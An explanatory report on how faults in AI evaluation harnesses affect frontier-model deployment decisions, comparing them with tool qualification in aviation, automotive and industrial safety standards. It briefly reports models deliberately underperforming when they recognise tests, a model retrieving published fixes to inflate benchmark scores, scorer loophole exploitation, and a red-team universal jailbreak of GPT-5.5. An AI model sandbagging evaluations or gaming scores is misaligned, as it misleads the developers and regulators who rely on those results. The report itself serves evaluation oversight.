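# Assurance of the evaluation software behind frontier AI deployment decisions

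## How an evaluation score reaches a deployment decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make its release hazardous, such as helping a person with little training make a known biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network without human direction. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, run these tests before release and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, who may have access to it and sometimes whether to release it at all.

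The scores come from software, and software has faults. In aviation, car manufacturing and industrial control, safety standards require engineers to show that a testing tool is reliable if a fault in it could let a dangerous error go unnoticed. Whether AI evaluation software needs similar assurance depends on what it does, how it fails and how much the final decision is based on its output.

### One attempt, from task to threshold

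The evaluation harness is all the software that runs tasks on a model, connects the model to tools, scores its attempts and aggregates the scores. Suppose one task in a hacking test is to break into a web server and read a secret string of characters from a file on it. The harness loads the task's written instructions, files, time limit and success criterion. It then starts the task environment, which here consists of two isolated virtual computers, the target server and a machine for the model to work from.

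A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the part of the harness that lets the model act, and it consists of the prompts, tools, control loop, memory and retry rules. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, returns their output and prompts it for the next step. This loop may repeat hundreds of times, until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

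The scorer then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the hacking task, the scorer can be a few lines of code that compare the submitted string with the correct one. A laboratory protocol has no single right answer, so its scorer may be a human expert or a second model with a marking scheme.

The same model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so the harness repeats each task and combines the results. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an average score of 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of ordinary command-line work. Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks 15 times, for a total of 1,335 attempts, each in its own isolated environment. In a threshold evaluation, the developer compares such a score with a level fixed beforehand. A score above that level is a reason for stronger safeguards, while a lower score supports a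 rule-out, the conclusion that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

The result depends on the chosen elicitation settings as well as on code. These settings are the scaffold, prompts, tools, token budget, number of attempts and model variant, and they determine how much of its capability a model shows. Sources define "harness" differently. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) limits it to the model-facing structure, which this report calls the scaffold, and treats environment and scoring as separate.

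A harness can also work exactly as intended and still measure the wrong thing. If the hacking task fails because someone left a file out of the environment, the software is at fault. If the task runs perfectly but doesn't require some skills that real intruders need, the test is badly designed. Software assurance addresses only the first problem, but either can lead to a wrong decision.

### The determination for Claude Opus 4.6

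Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document that tied capability levels to tiers of protection called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company had to determine whether the model had crossed either of two thresholds that required more protection than Anthropic already had in place: AI R&D-4, for automating AI research, and CBRN-4, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

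Anthropic began testing before training ended, evaluating several snapshots (copies of the model saved at different points) and, last, the release candidate. Some snapshots had gone through broad safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions without that training, which would answer dangerous questions that the finished product refuses. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so Anthropic considered all their scores in its assessment, and in many of the dangerous-capability evaluations it reported the highest. This is a sensible guard against a snapshot that happens to be weak in one field, but it doesn't protect against a fault that affects every snapshot, such as a broken task or a scaffold that fails to keep track of progress in long tasks.

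Three teams, covering biology, cyber and AI development, wrote up their findings in a capability report. A separate internal group, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy inside the company, and the chief executive made the determination after receiving both the report and the critique. Besides automated scores, the evidence included red teaming (attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour), assessments by outside organisations, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

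For AI research, Anthropic had set benchmark levels below which it could easily rule out that a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels, so the automated scores did not support a simple rule-out. The threshold itself was far more demanding, requiring that a model be able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company ruled this out mainly from qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could do such a job with current or near-future scaffolding.

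This is thin evidence for such an important conclusion. The respondents worked for the company that was about to release the model, and some of them thought that Opus 4.6 would already qualify if it had a sufficiently powerful scaffold. An experimental scaffold had more than doubled its performance on one automated task. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks of a misaligned model to an acceptable level. Anthropic acknowledged the uncertainty and prepared a Sabotage Risk Report to that standard anyway, so a mistaken rule-out would have mattered less than it might seem.

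The other two fields relied on harness scores in different ways. For CBRN-4, the important result came from an uplift trial with experts, in which Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and made critical errors that left the protocols unworkable. Anthropic still said it could not rule out CBRN-4 as clearly as it would have liked, partly because it had a limited understanding of who might attempt such a weapon and which abilities they would need. Better evaluation software would not remove that doubt. For cyber, the policy set no formal threshold, and the model had saturated the tests, scoring about 100% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, with 30 tries at each. Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. It also disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation infrastructure.

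In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that release under ASL-3 was correct, but thought the process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for the next generation of models. The AI research case partly supports his view. Benchmarks served as a first filter there. A model well below the threshold would have needed little further argument, while a model at the threshold required human judgement. A faulty harness is most dangerous at this filter, because a low score can end the inquiry before anyone examines the model more closely.

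### Current procedure at Anthropic

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. It still publishes a system card with each release and, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a broader risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz read the new version as a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time. He thought the most important parts were the risk reports, a published safety roadmap, and points at which senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which helps choose the board) can veto a large advance in capability.

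Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz had objected to the weapons change, which he regarded as a weakening. The threshold had covered significant help to people making such weapons, but the revised wording covers only a model that can stand in for scarce, world-class expertise.

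Two system cards from September 2026 show the revised tests in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It also found the model well below the company's human researchers at AI research, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, tested the model and agreed.

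Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 based its conclusion on novel weapons largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified the earlier model. For AI research, Anthropic relied on internal measures, which did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. Anthropic has since released newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which its *Announcements* page dates to 9 November 2026.

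Relying on a related model's assessment saves work and is reasonable when that assessment was thorough, but any mistake in it carries over to every model judged by it. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic skipped some manual tests for Opus 4.8 because it had already assessed a stronger model. By July, in *Claude Opus 5*, he was complaining that models had saturated the autonomy evaluations and that the company was "going on vibes". The phrase is harsh, but Anthropic had described much the same shift from scores to impressions in its own account of Opus 4.6.

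### Current procedure at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives automated scores a more definite role. It covers three fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

Every model the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with indicative thresholds that OpenAI sets in advance. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert red teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. Company leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation,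 under the oversight of a board committee. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the capability is absent and recommend nothing further.

Under this last provision, a harness score can nearly settle a decision by itself. However, the framework also commits OpenAI to testing with the best available scaffolds and a model variant that rarely refuses, and to treating any one-time result as a lower bound on what a model can do. The advisory group must also use its judgement about all the evidence, including how robust the evaluation methods were.

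OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) shows an ordinary application. OpenAI treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but placed none at High in self-improvement or at Critical in cybersecurity. In testing, the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, found vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Because OpenAI ruled out the Critical level based on failed attempts, the reliability of that conclusion depends on the software in which the models made them.

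A month later the company took the opposite approach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, extended monitoring to every agentic use of the model, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Under a precautionary rule of this kind, strong scores are enough to trigger protections without proof that the model has the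 capability.

Later that month OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's most recent description of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), sets out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one to the next. OpenAI has added safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because more time was needed to meet OpenAI's standards. Capability scores are now one input, alongside evidence about a model's behaviour and about the sandboxes and monitors around it.

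### Why the direction of an error matters

In a rule-out, a score that is too low has very different consequences from one that is too high. A score that understates what the model can do makes a dangerous model look safe. The developer then releases it with safeguards meant for a weaker system, and may learn of the mistake only from misuse. OpenAI mentions several ordinary causes of low scores, including missing files, unreliable tools, scoring that requires details missing from the task instructions, and models that refuse the test question. A model may also underperform deliberately when it recognises a test.

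An overstated score leads to unnecessary restrictions. It can arise when the model finds a hidden answer file, exploits a loophole in the scorer, or has seen the task in its training data. OpenAI conceded that its stronger cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 create friction for benign users. It argued that the models were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. If so, unnecessary restrictions also take a useful tool away from defenders. Overstated scores are easier to discover than understated ones, because a developer has good reason to read the transcripts and look for a flaw when a high score holds up a product. There is less reason to check a low score that everyone expected, and under OpenAI's 2025 framework such a score could settle the question without further investigation.

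Developers also test safeguards by measuring how often attacks succeed. If the harness understates that rate, weak safeguards look sound. OpenAI reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A universal jailbreak is a single attack pattern that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The experts built a custom scaffold that preserved the pattern through long exchanges and applied it to all the malicious cyber queries that OpenAI had supplied. A test with simpler prompting could have missed the weakness and would have supported only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist simple attacks. Conversely, a test that gives the attacker an unrealistically large budget will make a safeguard look weaker than it is in practice.

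In both kinds of test, the dangerous error is a success that the harness fails to produce or record. A scorer that wrongly rejects correct answers makes a model look safer than it is in a test of bioweapons knowledge, and makes safeguards look stronger than they are in a test of jailbreaks. In a commercial benchmark, the same scorer would make the product look worse than it is, so the developer would have a strong incentive to find the bug.

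## How safety standards classify and qualify verification tools

The safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial control systems deal with unreliable testing tools through tool qualification, which means showing that engineers can rely on a tool for a stated use without checking its output by other means. The standards require this whether or not anyone has a commercial reason to look for faults in the tool.

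The aviation rules are the most detailed. DO-178C, published in 2011, sets objectives for developing and checking the software on aircraft, and DO-330 does the same for the tools used in that work. RTCA, an American standards organisation, wrote both in a joint committee with EUROCAE, its European counterpart. American and European regulators recognise the two standards in nearly identical guidance, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). Neither guidance document is mandatory. A manufacturer in Europe may use another method if the method ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

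### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C requires developers, among other things, to review source code against coding rules, test the program against its requirements and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from a user group of the two standards bodies, explains that a tool needs no qualification if it plays no part in showing compliance or if engineers verify its output independently. Compilers, which translate source code into the program that runs on the aircraft, could easily insert errors, but they usually need no qualification because later testing of the application checks their output.

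This exemption is much harder to use for a verification tool, which cannot put an error into the product but can fail to detect one. Engineers can inspect the code that a generator has written, but the most important output of a verification tool is often a report that it found nothing, and rereading the report will not reveal what the tool missed. For these tools, the independent check must also confirm the activity that the tool eliminated, reduced or automated. In practice, somebody has to repeat much of the work, which removes most of the tool's benefit.

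One alternative to qualifying a complex tool is to have it produce evidence that a simpler program can check. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, by Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, describes case studies of both approaches using Kind 2, a model checker, which is a program that determines mathematically whether a design can ever break a stated rule. In one, they produced a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. In the other, Kind 2 generated proof certificates for its results and a separate, qualified proof checker verified them, so Kind 2 did not have to be qualified. The second approach depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find, and most testing tools produce no comparable evidence.

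A developer can also use a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) says that the qualified tool must then cover all the objectives that apply to the output and run in a suitable configuration, that the unqualified tool must not interfere with it, and that no single error should affect both. Tools that share a code library could share its faults, so the arrangement is more convincing if separate teams develop the tools using different technical approaches. Just running two dissimilar tools is usually not an alternative to qualification. Pothon explains in separate guidance that this changes the development process, so the developer must reassess whether each tool needs qualification and at what level.

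A tool is also qualified for a specific project. DO-178C defines qualification as the process necessary to obtain certification credit for a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system", where certification credit means acceptance that the tool's work satisfies an objective. Vendors can sell packages of supporting evidence, but not a tool already qualified for every aircraft. Companies can also qualify tools they wrote themselves.

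### Three criteria and five levels

How much evidence a tool needs depends on what its failure could do and on how dangerous the aircraft software is. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, explain that the software levels reflect the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Level A is the most critical, and Level E has no objectives to satisfy. DO-178C then sorts tools by three criteria:

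- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error. A program that generates source code from diagrams is the usual example.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates a verification process and could fail to detect an error, and whose output the developer also uses to justify dropping or reducing some other process. The other process may be a different verification step, or a development step that could affect the airborne software.
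- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could fail to detect an error but whose output justifies nothing beyond the check it performs. An example is a code checker that compares source code with a project's coding rules.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), one of five grades of rigour in DO-330, with TQL-1 the strictest. The FAA and EASA texts contain the same correspondence:

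| What the tool can do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: put an error in | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, while justifying the loss of another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error, and nothing more | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 because DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks, which Pothon calls filters. Suppose a program contains 1,000 errors. A code review finds 90% of them and later tests find 90% of the rest, so 10 survive. If a tool replaces the review and fails completely, the tests still catch 900 and 100 survive. If the developer has also used the tool's clean report to justify skipping the tests, all 1,000 reach the aircraft, ten times as many from the same fault in the tool. These figures are invented, and real checks often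 miss the same errors, but they show why the claim a developer makes for a tool matters as much as the tool itself.

Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, gives model-based testing as a typical case. A developer designs the software as a model, tests the model, and uses a qualified generator to turn it into source code. The model-testing tool meets criterion 2 because testing the model replaces some or all of the verification of the generated code. A mistake the tool misses therefore has fewer chances of being caught later. The same is true of a dangerous capability missed by an evaluation meant to rule it out.

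DO-178B, the 1992 edition, had only two tool categories, development and verification. DO-178C, the 2011 revision, divided verification tools between criteria 2 and 3. If a developer wants to claim compliance with DO-178C using a verification tool qualified under DO-178B, the FAA expects the developer to requalify the tool at TQL-4 when it falls under criterion 2 and the software is at Level A or B. If the same tool falls under criterion 3, the developer may continue with the old qualification process.

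A developer who cannot obtain the evidence for TQL-4 may still qualify the tool at TQL-5, claim credit only for the check the tool performs, and keep the other checks. Pothon also describes a gradual route, in which the developer starts at TQL-5, keeps the other checks running and records what they find. If some of them never detect an error, the developer may propose dropping them and use the tool's service history as part of the case for TQL-4. This is reasonable, but the record is persuasive only if the software contained errors to find. A long run of clean results could also mean that the tool and the other checks miss the same errors.

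The scheme is lenient in places. A criterion 3 tool needs only TQL-5 even when it checks Level A software, and at Levels C and D the required TQL is the same whether or not the developer has used the tool to justify dropping another process. This is partly because the committee did not want to "raise the bar" for ordinary verification tools and so discourage people from using them. According to Pothon, it regarded automated tools as potentially more reliable than people at certain types of analysis, and it wanted assurance that a tool was at least as dependable as the manual process it replaced. That is a modest requirement, and a weak one if the manual process was poor.

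### What TQL-5 requires

Most tools are at TQL-5, which has 14 objectives, compared with 76 at TQL-1, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. Qualification at TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box, so nobody needs to see its source code or know how its developer built it. The team that relies on the tool does most of the qualification work.

The user first establishes that the tool needs qualification and then writes its tool operational requirements, which state what the project needs the tool to do. These can leave out functions that the project will not use. LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a white paper from a vendor of testing tools, adds that the requirements must be verifiable, consistent and detailed enough to show that the tool's output corresponds to the activity it replaces. For example, "finds coding errors" would be too vague to test, but "reports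 every use of a variable before the program has given it a value" would be usable because an engineer can write a short program containing that mistake and see whether the tool reports it.

Next, the user installs the tool in its operational environment, where the project will run it, and tests it there. DO-330 distinguishes verification, which establishes that the tool meets its operational requirements, from validation. Validation establishes that those requirements are complete and relevant to the credit the developer wants, and that the running tool meets all the needs of the process it serves. A tool can pass verification and fail validation if its requirements leave something out. The vendor of a commercial tool can do some of the verification against its own general requirements, but the user is still responsible for validation.

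Validation compares the tool with the task it takes over, but does not establish whether that task was a good way to find errors. DO-178C settled that question by making the task an objective.

Further objectives require the user to identify and archive the items that make up the qualification, so that it is clear which version the evidence covers. The user must also review the tool's known problems and decide whether any affect the operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this may be difficult without information from the vendor, but the committee thought it necessary because a known limitation might reduce the credit a developer can claim.

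TQL-5 does not require separate plans and development standards for the tool, but quality assurance still applies. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1008 Inconsistency between Tool Qualification Assurance objectives and Tool Planning process objectives* (2018) explains that quality assurance is meant to ensure that the developer has described all the relevant processes and applies them consistently. The descriptions go into the certification plan for the aircraft software. The Forum's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) gives the minimum contents: an overview of the tool's functions and interfaces, the evidence that the developer will produce, the responsibilities of each organisation, and any special considerations, such as how the developer will ensure that the tool is deterministic.

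The evidence applies only to the configuration that the user tested. If the tool or its operational environment changes, even if the only change is a new workstation, EASA expects the developer to analyse the effect and then reverify or requalify the tool. When only the environment changes, the user can usually do this without the tool's developer, by showing that the earlier tests still represent the new environment and by reviewing the operational checks.

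Sometimes the test environment also needs qualification. Developers often run tests on an emulator, which is software that imitates the aircraft's computer. For those tests to count as evidence that the program is compatible with the real computer, developers have to qualify the emulator at TQL-5 by showing that the two environments are equivalent. They can do this by running a representative set of tests in both and comparing the results. Afterwards they may use the emulator alone, but only for tests in which it reveals errors as well as the real computer does.

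### What TQL-4 adds

TQL-4 requires the tool's developer to write requirements that describe all of the tool's functions, including any that the user did not ask for, and to provide more detail about its architecture. Someone must then verify that the tool complies with those requirements. The unrequested functions need attention because one of them might interfere with a function that the project relies on. Qualifying only some of the tool's functions, or qualifying them at different levels, requires a protection mechanism that prevents the less rigorously tested functions from affecting the others.

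The tool also needs its own development plans and standards at this level, so the vendor of a commercial tool normally has to cooperate. If the vendor's records are incomplete, DO-330 allows the applicant to add the missing data, which can be a lot of work for someone who did not write the tool.

Neither level requires an outside company to do the checking, and a tool's user and developer may work for the same firm. DO-178C does require independence for certain objectives on more critical software, meaning that someone other than the person who produced an item must verify it. Pothon notes that when one tool verifies another's output to meet such an objective, the two tools need a higher degree of separation. The TQL alone therefore does not determine the degree of independence, which also depends on what the tool is checking.

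### Tools that build or check other tools

DO-330 has a rule for tools used to qualify other tools, which prevents an endless chain of tools that each need assurance. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) quotes and explains it. The rule applies when a tool replaces, reduces or automates part of another tool's qualification and nobody verifies the first tool's output. The first tool needs the same TQL as the second if it could insert an error into the second, and TQL-5 if it could only fail to detect an error there.

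Suppose a company is developing an analyser that needs TQL-4. It generates part of the analyser's code with another program and does not verify the result, so the code generator needs TQL-4 too. The company also uses an automated test program to compare the analyser's output with the correct answers. The test program could miss a fault in the analyser but could not cause one, so it needs TQL-5. Criterion 2 does not apply to tools used to develop or verify other tools, so the test program stays at TQL-5 even if the company has used its results to justify dropping other checks on the analyser. The rule does not extend to tools used in qualifying a TQL-5 tool, so the company does not have to qualify the tools it uses to qualify the test program.

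This is a practical place to stop, but a faulty test script, which nobody has to qualify, could hide a flaw in a TQL-5 tool. The standard allows this risk at its lowest level of rigour.

### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety systems that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, and committees in several industries have derived their own standards from it. It divides offline support tools, which help engineers develop a system, into three classes. LDRA summarises them as follows:

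- T1 tools have no effect on the executable code. Text editors and requirements-management tools are examples.
- T2 tools support verification. They cannot put an error into the code, but they could cause engineers to miss one.
- T3 tools produce output that directly or indirectly contributes to the executable code.

For T2 and T3 tools, engineers must assess how heavily they rely on the tool and how it could fail in ways that may affect the software. They must take "appropriate mitigation measures" for any such failure they identify, but according to LDRA, IEC 61508 doesn't detail these measures further. EN 50128, the railway standard, has almost the same three classes and requires a justification for choosing each T2 or T3 tool, again without much detail about the evidence. This flexibility suits IEC 61508, which covers many industries, but two competent teams could reach quite different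 conclusions about how much testing the same tool needs. The vocabulary also differs from aviation's, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software warns that IEC 61508 uses "qualification" to mean a level of quality that a tool must have before use.

### Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles and is much more specific about tools. The development team answers two questions. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one in a safety-related part of the vehicle, and TI2 if it could do either. Tool error detection runs from TD1, which represents high confidence that the team would prevent or detect the tool's mistakes, to TD3, the lowest confidence. The answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

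| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

ISO 26262 requires no further qualification for a TCL1 tool, which is how it handles output that engineers check by other means. This approach is more gradual than the aviation exemption because the team estimates how likely it is to catch a mistake. The team must explain the estimate in writing, but it is still a judgement by people who would prefer to avoid the extra work. A code generator and a test tool can receive the same confidence level, since inserting an error and missing one both count as TI2. In aviation, the two tools can be four qualification levels apart.

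The acceptable methods of qualification depend on the TCL and on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D for the part of the vehicle, with D the most demanding. The recommendations for a TCL2 tool are:

| Method | ASIL A to C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Recommended |
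| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended |

Confidence from use requires that people have already used the tool for the same purpose, in comparable cases and circumstances. To evaluate the development process, many companies rely on a certificate from one of the TÜV inspection organisations. DO-330 gives no credit for such a certificate and requires the tool to be qualified on each project. Validation is closest to the aviation approach, since the team tests the tool systematically and compares the results with the expected ones. ISO 26262 also requires a different person to review the reports on the tool's evaluation and qualification.

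For a TCL2 tool on an ASIL D project, ISO 26262 gives development in accordance with a safety standard the same rating as validation, and it still recommends the other two methods. These recommendations do not support LDRA's claim that there is "no alternative" to validation. LDRA sells support packages for validation, so its advice calls for some caution. Its preference for testing a tool in the user's own environment is sound, however, because a certificate for the vendor's development process cannot show that a user has installed or configured the tool wrongly.

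### A structural-coverage analyser under the three standards

A structural-coverage analyser records which parts of a program ran during testing. Suppose a control program has a branch of code for handling a failed sensor, and no test triggers it. The analyser should report that the branch did not run, so that engineers write the missing test. If it wrongly reports that the branch ran, it adds no error to the program, but nobody writes the test, and a mistake already in the branch may survive until a sensor fails in service.

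In aviation, a coverage analyser is normally a criterion 3 tool, so it needs TQL-5 at every software level from A to D. The team writes operational requirements for the coverage measurements it needs and tests the analyser on small programs for which it already knows the right answers. Some of those programs must deliberately include code that does not run, because otherwise an analyser that marked everything as covered would pass. The team runs the tests with the compiler, settings and computers that the project will use, and keeps the results with a record of the analyser's exact version.

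The analyser moves to criterion 2 if the team uses its reports to justify dropping another activity. For example, a team might argue that full coverage shows there is no unreachable code, so it can skip a separate review for it. At Level A or B the analyser would then need TQL-4, which calls for requirements covering all its functions and evidence that it meets them. At Level C or D it would stay at TQL-5. The team could avoid qualification by having engineers work out the coverage by hand, but on a large program they would be doing the work the tool was bought to save.

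Under IEC 61508, the analyser is in class T2, so the team has to consider how it might misreport coverage and what the consequences would be. The team might run the analyser on sample programs with known gaps, or have an engineer trace a selection of results by hand. Either could be suitable, and the team has to justify its choice.

Under ISO 26262 the analyser's impact is TI2, and its confidence level depends on the rest of the project. If a second, unrelated method would very probably expose a false coverage report, the team can argue for TD1, in which case the analyser needs no qualification. If nothing else would expose it, the rating is TD3 and the analyser is at TCL3. LDRA puts its own suite, which includes a coverage analyser, at TCL1 or TCL2 and considers TCL2 realistic in most cases. For an ASIL D project, LDRA supplies test programs with expected results, but the user is responsible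 for ensuring that these programs include every programming construct in the project's code. Otherwise, the analyser could pass all of its validation tests and still measure coverage wrongly where the code uses a missing construct.

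## Faults in task environments and computing infrastructure

A coverage analyser examines a program that engineers can rerun under the same conditions, but an evaluation harness has to create the conditions for every attempt. If any part of this set-up fails, even a scorer that works perfectly will record a result that depends little on the model's ability.

### How a run goes wrong before scoring

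Most environment faults make the score too low because they remove something the model needs to complete the task, but faults that give the model access to the answer make it too high.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool, package or file | Understated | The same "not found" error in many runs, or every model failing the task |
| Failing website, tool or model server | Understated | Timeouts and rejected requests, or sometimes just a blank answer |
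| Memory or time limit too tight | Understated | A run that stops abruptly, often during an installation or a long computation |
| Files or settings left over from earlier work | Overstated if they contain the answer, understated if they break the task | The model opens old files just before it succeeds, or results depend on the order of the runs |
| Internet open by mistake | Overstated if the model looks up the answer, understated if it pursues the wrong target | Outside addresses in the network log |
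| Internet closed by mistake | Understated | Failed downloads |
| Server supplies a different model version | Either | Often nothing except a sudden change in scores |

A missing component often causes every model to fail in the same way. *Beyond Final Code* (2025), a comparison of eight coding agents (models working through a scaffold), identifies three such tasks in SWE-bench, a public benchmark of repairs to real software. In two of them, the harness failed while setting up or collecting the tests, so no repair could have passed. The third had a scoring fault. Every model can also fail a task because it is very hard, so someone has to read the error message before attributing the failure to the environment. Even small omissions can lower scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a hacking evaluation on which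 the research group Transluce raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

Failing services are harder to recognise. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) describes cases in which a website had shut down or a tool could not read an audio or video file, so agents failed even though they had planned the right steps. Those failures at least left an error in the log. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports on 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, in which some failures left no error. Companies that provide models over the internet limit how many requests a customer can send. If an agent reaches the limit and neither retries nor reports the problem, the harness records a wrong answer, and the result looks the same as a weak model's. The paper also reports that Together AI, a hosting company, had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version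 under the same name, so evaluations before and after the change tested different models.

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks that will not run. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. Leaving out the other 23 is better than counting them as failures, which could lower the score by up to 4.6 percentage points, but it may still overstate the score if they were harder than average.

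Leftover files can have a much larger effect in the other direction. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. It found that in 63% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest setting, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. After Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without help. Counting suspicious runs would therefore have greatly exaggerated the error in the score. Even the 14-point drop may overstate the error, since the restrictions could also have blocked legitimate uses of the internet.

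### How much memory limits change a score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures the effect of a single infrastructure setting. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

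The discrepancy came from how the cluster enforced limits on memory and processing power. Each attempt ran in a container, an isolated software environment with its own share of a computer's resources. For each container, the cluster has one setting for the resources it reserves and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a momentary rise in memory use could end the attempt. The leaderboard used a different hosting provider, which let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

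Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, keeping the Claude model, the tasks and the rest of the harness the same. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the setting had no effect.

| Resource limit | Runs ending in an infrastructure error | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
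|---|---|---|
| Recommended figure, strictly enforced | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times the recommended figure | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

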